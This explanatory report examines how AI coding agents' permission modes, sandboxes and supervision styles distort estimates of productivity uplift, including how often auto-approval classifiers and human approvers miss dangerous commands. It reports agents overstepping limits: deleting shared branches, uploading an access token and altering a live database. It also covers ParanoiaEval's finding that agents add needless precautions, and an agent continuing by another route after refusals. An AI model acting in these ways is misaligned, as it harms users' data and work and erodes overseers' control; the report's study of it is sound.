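# How autonomy settings affect estimates of AI productivity and uplift

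## Permission modes, sandboxes, supervision and the meaning of uplift

An AI coding agent is a program in which a language model reads a software project's files, edits them, runs commands on the computer and uses the results to choose its next action. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two current examples. Users decide how much the agent may do before it has to stop and wait for them. Researchers try to measure how much AI speeds people up, or what it lets them do that they could not do before. They usually compare people who have AI with people who do not, or one model with another. They often don't record how much freedom the agent had, although it can change the result.

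In a hypothetical example, a developer has to fix a web shop that charges tax twice on returned goods, a job that would take her 90 minutes without AI. If she requires the agent to ask before running each command, she writes the instruction, stays at the screen to approve some thirty commands, and checks the finished change, all in 45 minutes. If she turns approvals off, she spends 5 minutes giving the same model the same instruction, leaves for a 55-minute meeting while the agent finishes, and then spends 15 minutes reviewing the same code. The job then takes 75 minutes from start to finish but only 20 minutes of her time.

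A study of AI productivity that included this developer would have measured one of these afternoons. Unless the researchers recorded which one, a reader could not tell whether AI cut her work from 90 minutes to 45 or to 20.

### The parts of an autonomy setting

The two afternoons differ in their autonomy setting, the combination of permission mode, sandboxing and supervision style under which an agent works. The permission mode determines which actions need approval before they run. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems the agent can reach. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a page of the Codex manual, distinguishes the sandbox, which sets technical boundaries, from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop before crossing one.

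Supervision style is whether a person approves each of the agent's steps, watches and interrupts, or reviews only the result. The harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory, instructions and limits, can log the permission mode and the sandbox, but it has no entry for supervision. A developer can turn approvals off and still read every line, or leave them on and click "yes" to each command without reading it.

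### Claude Code

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, in its September 2026 edition, describes six modes.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | Intended use |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Manual | Reading files | Sensitive work; reviewing every action |
| acceptEdits | Reading, editing files, common file commands such as copying and moving | Code that the user reviews as the work goes on |
| plan | Reading, plus exploratory commands that pass an automatic check where auto mode is available | Exploring a project before changing it |
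| auto | Everything, with automatic safety checks in the background | Long tasks |
| dontAsk | Only tools that the user approved in advance | Scripts and automated pipelines |
| bypassPermissions | Everything, with a few exceptions | Isolated containers and virtual machines |

An auto-approve mode is any mode that lets the agent act without a person approving each action. Even Manual mode lets the agent read files without approval, so the term is useful mainly for actions that change something.

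Users can supplement the mode with rules for particular tools. An allow rule for the command that runs a project's tests lets them run in Manual without a prompt, and a deny rule blocks a command in every mode. "Manual" alone is therefore a poor description of a session, since a user with an allow rule for every shell command sees hardly any prompts. If that user switches to auto mode, Claude Code sets the rule aside and sends the commands through the automatic check, so the switch adds review.

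In plan mode, the user decides on the design of a change rather than on single commands. The agent explores the project and writes a plan, and in an ordinary session it cannot edit the source until the user approves the plan. The user then also chooses how the agent continues, for example in auto mode or with manual approval of each edit. At any other time, the user can switch modes with one keystroke. A single session can therefore pass through several modes, and a study that records only the starting mode may miss most of what happened.

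In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, replaces most human approvals. File reads and edits inside the project mostly go ahead without classifier review. Shell commands and network operations go to the classifier, which compares them with a list of blocked categories and with what the user asked for. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a fast filter that leans toward blocking checks these actions first, and a slower stage then examines whatever the filter flagged. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real tool calls (single actions by the agent) from its own employees. The fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4% of them.

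At that rate, a session with 500 harmless actions would have about two refusals, and after a refusal the agent receives a reason and usually finds another way to proceed. The figure comes from an earlier classifier, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from Anthropic employees, so the rate elsewhere today may be somewhat different. The rate would have to be many times higher for auto mode to take up as much of a person's attention as Manual does.

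Auto mode changes how the agent behaves as well as how its actions are approved. According to Anthropic's documentation as of late November 2026, it also nudges the model to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. When an instruction is ambiguous, the agent in Manual mode may ask what the developer meant, while the agent in auto mode is more likely to pick an interpretation and build it.

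Claude Code's default permission mode changed during 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode in March, when the default still required approval for every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. In September, sessions on Enterprise plans still started in Manual. By late November, auto mode was the built-in default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, if the user had a recent version of the program.

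Some exceptions remain. People who had set another default keep it, and organizations with Anthropic's configuration for health data start in Manual. Scripted runs also start in Manual. Because nobody is there to answer a prompt, Claude Code refuses every action that needs approval unless someone has approved it in advance. An automated benchmark that kept this default would test an agent that cannot do much of its work. For a study with human participants, the meaning of "Claude Code with default settings" changes between July and September 2026, and in September it also depends on the employer's plan.

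### Codex

Codex has separate settings for the sandbox and for approvals. In `read-only` mode, the agent can inspect files. In `workspace-write` mode, it can also edit files and run routine commands in the current project folder. The `danger-full-access` mode removes the sandbox's limits. Under the `on-request` approval policy, the agent works freely inside the sandbox but stops for approval before going outside it. Under the `never` policy, it doesn't prompt the user. A stricter policy, `untrusted`, stopped the agent before any command outside a trusted set, but *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI has retired it.

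According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of June 2026, Codex's default recommendation for folders under version control, where earlier code can be restored, is workspace-write with on-request approvals and no network access for commands. For other folders, it recommends read-only. OpenAI's newer permissions page, *权限* (Chinese for "permissions"), from September, presents the choice as three named modes and advises people to start most tasks with "Ask for approval", which also combines workspace-write with on-request approvals.

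Despite its name, "Ask for approval" mode runs edits and routine commands without a prompt as long as they stay in the project folder. Claude Code's Manual mode sounds similar but stops for approval before most edits and commands. Two research groups could therefore both report that their participants "approved the agent's actions" when one group's participants had to approve far more of them.

OpenAI's counterpart to auto mode is Auto-review, which leaves the sandbox unchanged and has a second agent review requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review, while the other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 and refused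 7. After 4 of the refusals Codex continued by a safer path, and after the other 3 it stopped and asked the user. Across sessions in general, Auto-review reduces stops for human approval roughly 200-fold.

In that example, the sandbox eliminated far more approval prompts than the reviewer did. In Claude Code, by contrast, the sandbox for shell commands is a separate feature that users can combine with auto mode or leave off. Without it, the classifier has to examine most shell commands. Because automatic approval works differently in the two products, an estimate from one may not apply to the other.

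The number of approval prompts also doesn't measure how much an agent was free to do. Codex doesn't prompt the user when it runs in the read-only sandbox with the `never` policy, but it can't change anything either. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode shows no prompts because it refuses any action it would otherwise have asked about. Product labels are unreliable too. Codex's full-auto option, which OpenAI has since removed, confined the agent to the workspace sandbox, whereas the full access option has no sandbox.

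### Five roles for the user

Since the vendors' modes do not line up, a scale that belongs to no product is useful. Such scales are old. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled work under the sea, and the levels of driving automation for cars are a later example. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and rank it by the role left to the user. They hold the model, the tools, the computer and the request constant (the request is for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) and vary only the role:

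1. Operator. The user plans and drives the work. The agent suggests search queries or completes a line of code, and carries out none of its own suggestions until the user approves.
2. Collaborator. User and agent share the planning and the work. The user edits the agent's plan, hands over the reading of reports, keeps the data analysis, and can take over at any point.
3. Consultant. The agent leads and consults the user about preferences and expert knowledge. The user can comment, pause the work and request changes, but may have no means of taking it over.
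4. Approver. The agent turns to the user only when something blocks it, such as a missing password or a consequential action that needs a signature.
5. Observer. The agent works alone. The user can read its log and press an emergency stop.

Several coding tool settings fit this scale fairly well. The user is an operator with autocompletion, largely a consultant in plan mode, and an approver in Codex with on-request approvals. In an unattended container run, the user is close to being an observer. That isn't true of an ordinary terminal session in bypassPermissions, because the developer can still interrupt and redirect the agent.

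The term "approver" can be misleading because on this scale it means the second-highest level of autonomy, where the user hears from the agent only occasionally. The developer who approved thirty commands one by one was much more involved than that. Her session doesn't fit any one level, because the agent did the planning, as it does at the higher levels, but could change nothing without her consent, as at the lowest.

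The scale also leaves out the sandbox. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and act on it. Agency depends partly on the tools an agent has. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it may run all day without supervision. A sandbox restricts agency, so a full description of an autonomy setting needs to include both the user's role and what the agent is able to do.

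Their most important claim for measurement is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Their example shows one model at all five levels, so a study that names only the model leaves out how much autonomy it had. They accept that capability influences autonomy, and vendors do tie the two together. Claude Code's auto mode does not support older models such as Opus 4.5, and a session with one of them starts in Manual. A researcher who compares Opus 4.5 with Opus 5 and leaves the defaults alone therefore changes the permission mode along with the model.

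### Uplift and the two clocks

Uplift is the change in a person's speed, output or success caused by access to AI, compared with a stated alternative. A programmer who closes six bug reports a week with an agent, and would have closed four without it, has an uplift of two reports a week, or 50%. The alternative can be no AI, last year's model, or the same model under another autonomy setting. An uplift figure means little unless the researchers say which one they used.

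Speed can be measured in elapsed time or active human time. Elapsed time runs from the start of a task to its end, which was 75 minutes for the developer who went to her meeting. Active human time includes only the time a person spends attending to the task, which was 20 minutes for the same developer.

| How she repaired the web shop | Elapsed time | Active human time |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Without AI | 90 minutes | 90 minutes |
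| With the agent, approving every command | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |
| With the agent, left to finish alone | 75 minutes | 20 minutes |

The agent made the developer 2 times as fast in elapsed time when she approved every command and 1.2 times as fast when she left it alone. In active human time, the figures are 2 and 4.5, so the order of the two settings is reversed. Elapsed time matters to a customer waiting for the repair, while active time matters to her employer, at least if she put the hours she saved to use.

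Uplift is hard to measure because it is defined as an effect caused by AI, and no developer can do the same task for the first time both with and without AI. In a randomized trial, researchers instead assign AI access by chance, either to developers or to tasks. For example, they might toss a coin for each of 200 bug reports and allow the agent only on heads. On average, the two groups of reports then differ only in access to AI, so the difference in their results estimates the uplift.

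The coin determines who may use the agent, but those people choose how to use it unless the researchers assign that as well. Suppose half the tasks in the AI group went like the developer's first afternoon and half like her second. The average elapsed time would be 60 minutes, and the researchers would report that AI makes people 1.5 times as fast. That average is correct for this mixture of habits, but no task in the trial took 60 minutes, and a different mixture would have produced a different number with the same model.

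Comparisons between settings also need random assignment. Anthropic said in its August announcement that, among Team and Enterprise customers who had adopted auto mode, users of the mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). The company did not explain how it made the comparison. Developers who adopted auto mode early may already have been more productive, which would confound the comparison. The figure is a reason to suspect that the permission mode affects output, but it doesn't show how much of the 25% the mode caused.

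## How much autonomy developers grant, and who grants more

Developers using the same agent and model can give it very different amounts of freedom. Usage records and surveys from 2026 suggest that the amount depends on who the developer is, how long they have used the tool and who employs them. These factors also affect how well people work, so a study that compares autonomy settings is partly comparing the people who chose them.

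### Approval and interruption in Claude Code

The most detailed usage records come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, when manual approval was still the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, stops to ask a question or is interrupted by the user.

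Experienced users auto-approve more and also interrupt more, which Anthropic interprets as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them. A developer who approves every action can stop a mistake by refusing the next request, but once she turns approvals off she has to interrupt the agent. If the agent in the web shop set out to rewrite the shipping charges along with the tax, she would refuse the request in Manual mode and interrupt the agent in an auto-approve mode. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Both rates are averages over all sessions at a given level of experience, so they don't show that the interruptions happened in the auto-approved sessions.

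It is also unclear whether individual developers loosened their settings over time. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so a person had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 by the time the study appeared. Someone who uses an agent that heavily may have preferred auto-approve from the first week. Some newcomers were probably approving actions by hand only because they hadn't yet changed the default. Either way, heavy, experienced users contribute a disproportionate share of the auto-approved sessions, which creates much the same problem for a productivity study.

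The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that better models were not the only cause. That seems right, but turn length is a rough measure of how much freedom users gave, because turns also get shorter with faster models and longer with more ambitious tasks. The 99.9th percentile also depends heavily on who is using the product. It fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling and people were returning from holiday projects to their jobs.

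All of this describes one company's product. Developers who use other agents, with other defaults, may behave differently.

### After automatic approval spread

By mid-2026, many sessions that looked manual involved few approvals. As of June, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything, such as a rule allowing any Python command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions mode. When prompts appeared, users approved 97% of them, but they rejected 39% of plans.

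A 97% approval rate would be reasonable if nearly every request were harmless. To find out whether people read the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, which replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than a developer at work, and Anthropic published the result as part of its case for auto mode. Even allowing generously for both, it looks as if supervision can fall sharply within an hour of Manual mode.

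By then, automatic approval was close to standard at the companies that make the agents. Trębacz and colleagues reported in April that most of OpenAI's internal use of the Codex desktop app, measured in tokens (the units of text a model processes), was in Auto-review mode. In July, two Anthropic employees told the programmer Simon Willison that almost everyone there used auto mode. People elsewhere were more cautious. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey of technologists, found that 59% used agents at work, while 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot.

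None of these figures covers the months after Claude Code's default changed in August. Before then, a Claude Code user in an auto-approve mode had usually chosen it. Since the change, users in Manual are more likely than those in auto-approve modes to have chosen their setting, or to have had an employer choose it for them. Researchers who pool sessions from both periods will therefore group different kinds of users under the same mode.

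### The person and the activity

Usage records show what people did but little about who they were. The best evidence on that comes from *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 203 developers in August and September. Respondents rated how independently the agent worked in up to 11 activities, such as testing, documentation and planning, on a scale from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). For testing, 53% of respondents gave a 4 or 5, compared with 34% for planning. Yet 12% closely supervised the agent even in testing, and 13% let it plan independently.

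To compare the two sources of variation, Wu and colleagues fitted a model that treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + developer's tendency + activity's tendency + remainder

The variance of the ratings, a measure of how widely they spread, then splits into three parts.

| Source of variation | Share of variance | 95% confidence interval |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Differences between developers | 27.6% | 22.7% to 32.7% |
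| Differences between activities | 2.1% | 0.4% to 4.8% |
| Remainder | 70.3% | |

The developer explains about thirteen times as much of the variance as the activity does, but together they explain less than half of it. The rest includes measurement error and differences between tasks within one activity. It also includes personal patterns, such as a developer who lets the agent work freely on tests but not on deployment, so the developer's full share could be larger than 27.6%.

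It could also be smaller. Two people who supervise an agent in the same way may rate it 3 and 4 because one uses the scale more generously. That would appear in the model as a difference between developers.

Averaging over many tasks also makes personal tendencies more prominent, because the remainders partly cancel and the tendencies don't. If the remainders are independent, they contribute only about 6.4 (70.3 / 11) to the variation between developers' averages over all 11 activities, while the tendencies contribute 27.6. The tendencies would then account for about four-fifths of that variation. Adding tasks to a study with few developers therefore can't remove the problem.

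The survey also suggests that researchers can infer little about how closely developers supervise an agent from how carefully they review its code. Among respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, and the difference was not statistically significant. Respondents who granted more autonomy did not seem to compensate by checking the agent's actions more closely. Wu and colleagues compared autonomy in each of 11 activities with approval habits for seven types of action, and in 48 of the 77 pairs, higher autonomy went with more frequent approval without close review.

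These are self-reports about the past month, and people may not remember how closely they read a prompt. The survey didn't ask about allow rules, and quickly approving a familiar command can be sensible. Wu and colleagues recruited respondents mainly through LinkedIn and Prolific, a paid survey platform, and kept 203 of 583 submissions, excluding 251 for suspiciously fast completion alone. The main estimates had the same direction in both channels, which is somewhat reassuring, but the sample doesn't represent developers in general.

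### Experience, risk and the task

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, surveyed 448 developers at Microsoft and classified their written answers by the highest level of AI autonomy they would accept. Developers with more AI experience and more tolerance for risk accepted more autonomy. Those who felt accountable for a task were less willing to let AI act on their behalf, and those who found a task demanding were more willing to let it make decisions.

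The last result suggests that autonomy settings don't depend only on the developer. If developers hand over their most demanding work, autonomous sessions will involve harder tasks as well as different people. However, Choudhuri and colleagues asked what developers wanted from AI over the next one to three years, not what they allowed it to do at the time. This may partly explain why tasks mattered more in their results than in the survey by Wu and colleagues. Another possible reason is that an activity such as "testing" covers both trivial and risky work.

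The same developer can also be stricter in some situations than in others. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% believed they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default and 33.6% had become less careful over time. 30.8% were more careful at work than on personal projects, and 82.2% were more likely to grant permission in an isolated environment. A sandbox can thus lead developers to loosen approvals and supervision, so the three parts of an autonomy setting tend to change together.

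User expertise is the clearest confounder, because it is associated with both autonomy and results. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at the task. Prompts from experts led to about 12 agent actions each, compared with about 5 for novices. The strictest measure of success required hard evidence, such as passing tests. Among sessions with the same kind and value of work, 15% of novice sessions met this standard, compared with 28% to 33% for users at the intermediate level or above.

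Expertise may therefore be a confounder, a factor that influences both the setting and the outcome and so creates a misleading link between them. In a hypothetical example, experts succeed in 30% of sessions and novices in 15%, regardless of permission mode. Experts auto-approve 40% of their sessions and novices 20%. If each group runs 1,000 sessions, 150 of the 600 auto-approved sessions succeed (25%), compared with 300 of the 1,400 manual ones (21%). Auto-approve appears to raise the success rate even though it has no effect in this example.

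The real pattern is less certain than the example because the same model judged expertise and success from the same transcripts, and a successful session may make the user look more expert. Actions per prompt also don't directly measure the permission mode, since an expert's precise instruction may keep the agent working longer under any setting.

### What employers and plans allow

Some developers can't choose their setting freely. Claude Code's managed settings let an employer turn off bypassPermissions and make the program ignore developers' own permission rules. Employers can also encourage more autonomy. Garner Health, a customer Anthropic describes, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

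GitHub offers similar controls for Copilot, its coding assistant. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) announced in June that administrators could stop the command-line version and the VS Code editor from skipping permission prompts. In July, GitHub (2026) described the same control for the Copilot app and confirmed that the employer's setting overrides the developer's. However, according to GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings reference*, the control blocks the command-line options that allow everything at once, but not the separate options that allow all tools or all file paths. A researcher who knows only the company's policy could therefore easily record the wrong setting.

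It is harder to say how many employers use these controls. A vendor survey reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Adoption Hits 97% but Governance Lags Behind* found that a quarter of organizations had no AI coding policy, but it did not cover permission modes. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak's account of the automatic reviewer in the code editor Cursor, gives a hint of how far workplaces can differ. About 7% of chats under that reviewer interrupted the user at least once, whereas some enterprise customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. The ratio between these figures means little because one counts chats and the other counts actions.

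A developer's subscription plan can also affect how much autonomy they grant. According to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026), auto mode reached the Pro plan only that week, about two months after its introduction. During those months, comparing auto mode users with everyone else would partly have meant comparing people on different plans.

Workplaces differ most in how many agents one person supervises. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, counted how many Codex agents each user ran at the same time during one week in June. Among users with organizational accounts outside OpenAI, 67.4% never ran two at once, and among individual users 63.9% never did. Inside OpenAI, only 10.7% kept to a single agent, and 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point in the week. OpenAI's staff have no limit on how much AI they use, and they had training sessions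 and colleagues to learn from. They are also unusually familiar with the models, so the company's policies can't explain all of the difference.

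## How approvals, waiting and parallel agents change the time a task takes

A developer can read a permission prompt in a few seconds, but she may take much longer to notice it, and the agent sits idle until she responds. An agent that runs without prompts never waits for her approval, but she may not discover its mistakes until it has finished. Whether a looser setting saves time depends on how often prompts leave the agent idle and how often mistakes are found late.

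### Two formulas

Working with an agent has five parts: specifying the task, approving actions, waiting, reviewing the result and fixing its errors. The parts count differently toward active human time and elapsed time.

active human time = specifying + approvals × attention per approval + watching + reviewing + own repair work

elapsed time = specifying + agent's working time + approvals × (delay + attention per approval) + reviewing + whole repair

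Watching is the part of the agent's working time that the developer spends following it on the screen. It takes her attention but doesn't lengthen the task. The delay is the time between a prompt appearing and her noticing it, which lengthens the task while she attends to something else. The two repair terms differ because she may hand part of the repair back to the agent. If she is also slow to notice that the agent has finished, elapsed time includes another delay. The example below leaves out that second delay.

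### Sixty approvals or one error

Suppose the developer from the web shop wants to move the shop to a new payment provider. She needs 5 minutes to write the instruction and 15 to review the result, and the agent needs 30 minutes to do the work. The agent stops for approval 60 times. She is answering email, so she takes 50 seconds to notice each request and another 10 to respond. The approvals take 10 minutes of her attention (60 × 10 seconds) and make the task 60 minutes longer (60 × (50 + 10) seconds).

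If she turns approvals off and all goes well, she saves both amounts. But suppose the agent misunderstands how the new provider handles refunds, a mistake she would have noticed at one of the prompts. She finds it only during her review and spends 40 minutes repairing it by hand.

| How she supervises | Active human time | Elapsed time |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Approves 60 actions while answering email | 30 minutes | 110 minutes |
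| Approves 60 actions and watches throughout | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| No approvals, no error | 20 minutes | 50 minutes |
| No approvals, one error | 60 minutes | 90 minutes |

If she turns approvals off and the error occurs, her active time is twice what it would be if she approved between emails, but she still finishes 20 minutes earlier. If she has the agent make the repair and spends only 10 of the 40 minutes on it herself, her active time is 30 minutes, the same as with approvals.

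If turning approvals off leads to the error in a fraction p of tasks, she spends an average of 40p minutes per task on repairs, and saves 10 minutes of active time and 60 minutes of elapsed time. Her average active time falls if p is below 25% and rises if it is above. Her average elapsed time falls whatever p is, because the 40-minute repair is shorter than the 60 minutes saved. When p is above 25%, turning approvals off therefore looks better or worse than keeping them depending on which time is measured.

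If the 60 actions carry equal and independent risks, a 25% chance per task corresponds to roughly one bad action in 200, so the agent doesn't have to be very unreliable. All of this assumes that she would catch every error at the prompt, which is generous.

### How long prompts and waits last

Ten seconds is a low estimate for a prompt that someone reads properly. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made 960 decisions on requests from agents that handled email, documents and purchasing. With an ordinary prompt, the median decision took 16.3 seconds, and volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Another group also saw the user's original restrictions and a summary of what the action would do given the agent's earlier steps. They approved 24.2% of the unsafe requests and took 33.2 seconds.

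At 33.2 seconds each, 60 approvals would take 33 minutes, more than the developer's whole active time in the first row of the table. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, a far higher share than developers would see at work, so developers may decide faster and less carefully. Still, the result suggests that approvals take little time mainly when people catch few unsafe requests.

The 50-second delay is an assumption, but people do leave agents unattended during short waits. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) observed 16 employees of a large technology company using agents to build web prototypes or make videos. With the ordinary interface, the median wait was 76 seconds. Participants left the agent's browser tab in 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of their waiting time in other tabs. In earlier interviews, one person reported missing the end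 of a run "all the time", even while watching for it.

What developers do while an agent runs depends on how long the run takes. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers who worked on production software usually gave agents small tasks, which one developer said took a "few dozen seconds to a minute", while an advanced user let agents run for 15 to 20 minutes. A developer can do little else during a run of under a minute, so active and elapsed time are nearly equal, but can finish something else during a 20-minute run.

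Waiting for AI used to matter less when measuring developers' effort. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. In 44 tasks with usable screen recordings, developers who were allowed AI spent about 4% of their time waiting for its output. Researchers could then use elapsed time as a measure of effort without much error, but they can't safely do so with agents that work alone for half an hour.

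The agent's working time also varies, partly because agents can take needless precautions. In *ParanoiaEval*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on tasks where some precaution was clearly unnecessary. Depending on the model and harness, the agents took unnecessary precautions in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs, such as making extra backups, repeating checks or asking the user to confirm a settled decision. Luo and colleagues designed the tasks to tempt agents into this, so the rates in ordinary work are probably lower. A developer who is watching can stop the extra work early, but one who has left has to wait for it to finish and then review it.

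### What approvals buy

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. At that rate, the developer would refuse about 4 of her 60 requests. Dividing by the number of refusals, she spends about 2.4 minutes of attention on approvals for each one, and the hour on the clock works out to about 14 minutes each. If the average refusal saves her more than 2.4 minutes of later work, the approvals take less of her attention than they save.

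The acceptance rate doesn't show how much harm a refusal prevented. A refused command might have deleted the shop's order history, or it might only have run the tests in a way the user disliked. Users may also approve commands without agreeing with them. Salerno and colleagues suggest that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

The best argument for approvals is that a few refusals may matter more than all the other decisions combined. In Anthropic's log of internal incidents, one agent deleted branches (parallel versions of the code) on a shared server because it misread an instruction. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third attempted to change the structure of a live database. A person who refused only these actions would have an acceptance rate close to 100% and still have prevented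 serious damage.

Whether approvals save more time than they take depends on how attentive the developer is. To use invented numbers, suppose that one action in 10,000 would destroy data that takes 40 hours to restore. The expected loss from 60 actions is then 14.4 minutes. A developer who caught every such action would save more than the 10 minutes she spent on approvals. If she caught only 13.6% of them, the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers caught planted commands, she would spend the same 10 minutes to save about 2.

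Anthropic tested the classifier that reviews actions in auto mode on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. If it caught 83% of the destructive actions in this example, it would save 12 minutes and require almost no attention. The 52 cases involve a different kind of danger from the planted commands, so the two detection rates aren't directly comparable. Anthropic says that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who carefully approves every action. That seems fair, though such people may be rare.

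*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents that mishandled files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval prompt contained too little information for the user to judge the request. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code. The counts don't show whether automatic or manual approval is more dangerous, because nobody knows how many sessions ran without incident under each.

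### What a sandbox adds and saves

With a sandbox, the user makes a few decisions before the work starts instead of many during it, as Anthropic's documentation explains for Claude Code. A sandbox also limits how much damage an error can do, and so how long a repair can take. It doesn't prevent misunderstandings, so the refund mistake would have happened inside any sandbox that let the agent edit the shop's code.

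A sandbox has to be set up and can block some of the agent's work. By default, the sandbox in the code editor Zed stops its agent from writing outside the project, making network requests or writing to the folder where the version control program Git keeps its records. Under those rules, the agent could edit the shop's payment code but couldn't download the new provider's software library or record its changes in Git. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

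Suppose the developer spends 30 minutes configuring a sandbox, which then removes 50 of the 60 approvals from every similar task. Each task now takes about 8 fewer minutes of her active time and 50 fewer minutes of elapsed time. She makes up the setup time by the end of her first task in elapsed time, but not until her fourth in active time. A trial that lasts one afternoon would therefore include all of the setup time but few of the savings. If the researchers configured the sandbox for her, the trial would include only the savings.

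Blocked actions can reduce the time an agent saves. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests, but the agent continued another way, and the developer could no longer tell whether it was staying within the intended limit. An agent that can't download a library might write its own replacement, which would take longer and give the developer more code to review.

### Several agents at once

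With several agents, how long a task takes no longer shows what it costs. Suppose the developer has three tasks like the payment job, each without approvals or errors. Done one after another, they take 150 minutes. If she instead starts all three before reviewing any of them, her afternoon looks like this:

| Task | She starts at minute | Agent finishes at minute | She finishes reviewing at minute | Elapsed time |
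| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Payments | 0 | 35 | 50 | 50 minutes |
| Shipping | 5 | 40 | 65 | 60 minutes |
| Stock list | 10 | 45 | 80 | 70 minutes |

She finishes all three tasks in 80 minutes, nearly doubling her output per hour. But the average task takes 60 minutes instead of 50, because finished work waits for her to review it. Timing each task separately would therefore suggest that working in parallel slowed her down. Adding up the three elapsed times would give 180 minutes of work, even though only 80 minutes passed.

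Her active time is still 20 minutes per task, which now limits her to three tasks an hour, however many agents she runs. With 60 approvals per task, a task takes 30 minutes of her attention and the limit falls to two an hour. The same approvals therefore reduce her output more when she has other agents to attend to than when she would have spent the time waiting.

The example also assumes that she can move between tasks without losing time. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers at Microsoft who regularly ran several sessions at once, most often three, largely to fill the time they would have spent waiting. The developers failed to notice when agents had stalled or needed an answer, lost track of which session was doing what, and struggled to resume their work after interruptions.

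Long and colleagues then had 16 developers do short coding tasks with and without a tool that helped them plan parallel work and showed which agents needed attention. With the tool, developers completed tickets (small assigned tasks) at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent at once at their peak. They didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The increase in output is a good reason for researchers to record how participants supervise agents as well as which permission mode they use.

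An agent can also divide a single task among subagents, which are other agents it starts. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) compares this with one agent working alone on randomly drawn programming tasks. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using copies of the same model as subagents brought a small gain at several times the cost. The subagents didn't overtake the single agent until they had spent about four times its average cost. The developer's attention may stay the same while the bill grows, and neither formula would include the extra cost.

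### METR's estimate from transcripts

In February 2026, METR tried to estimate time savings from 5,305 Claude Code transcripts of ordinary work, which seven of its technical staff had produced in January. An AI model read a summary of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts without AI. METR divided that estimate by the time the person had spent working with Claude Code. The time-savings factor ranged from about 1.5 to about 13 across the seven people.

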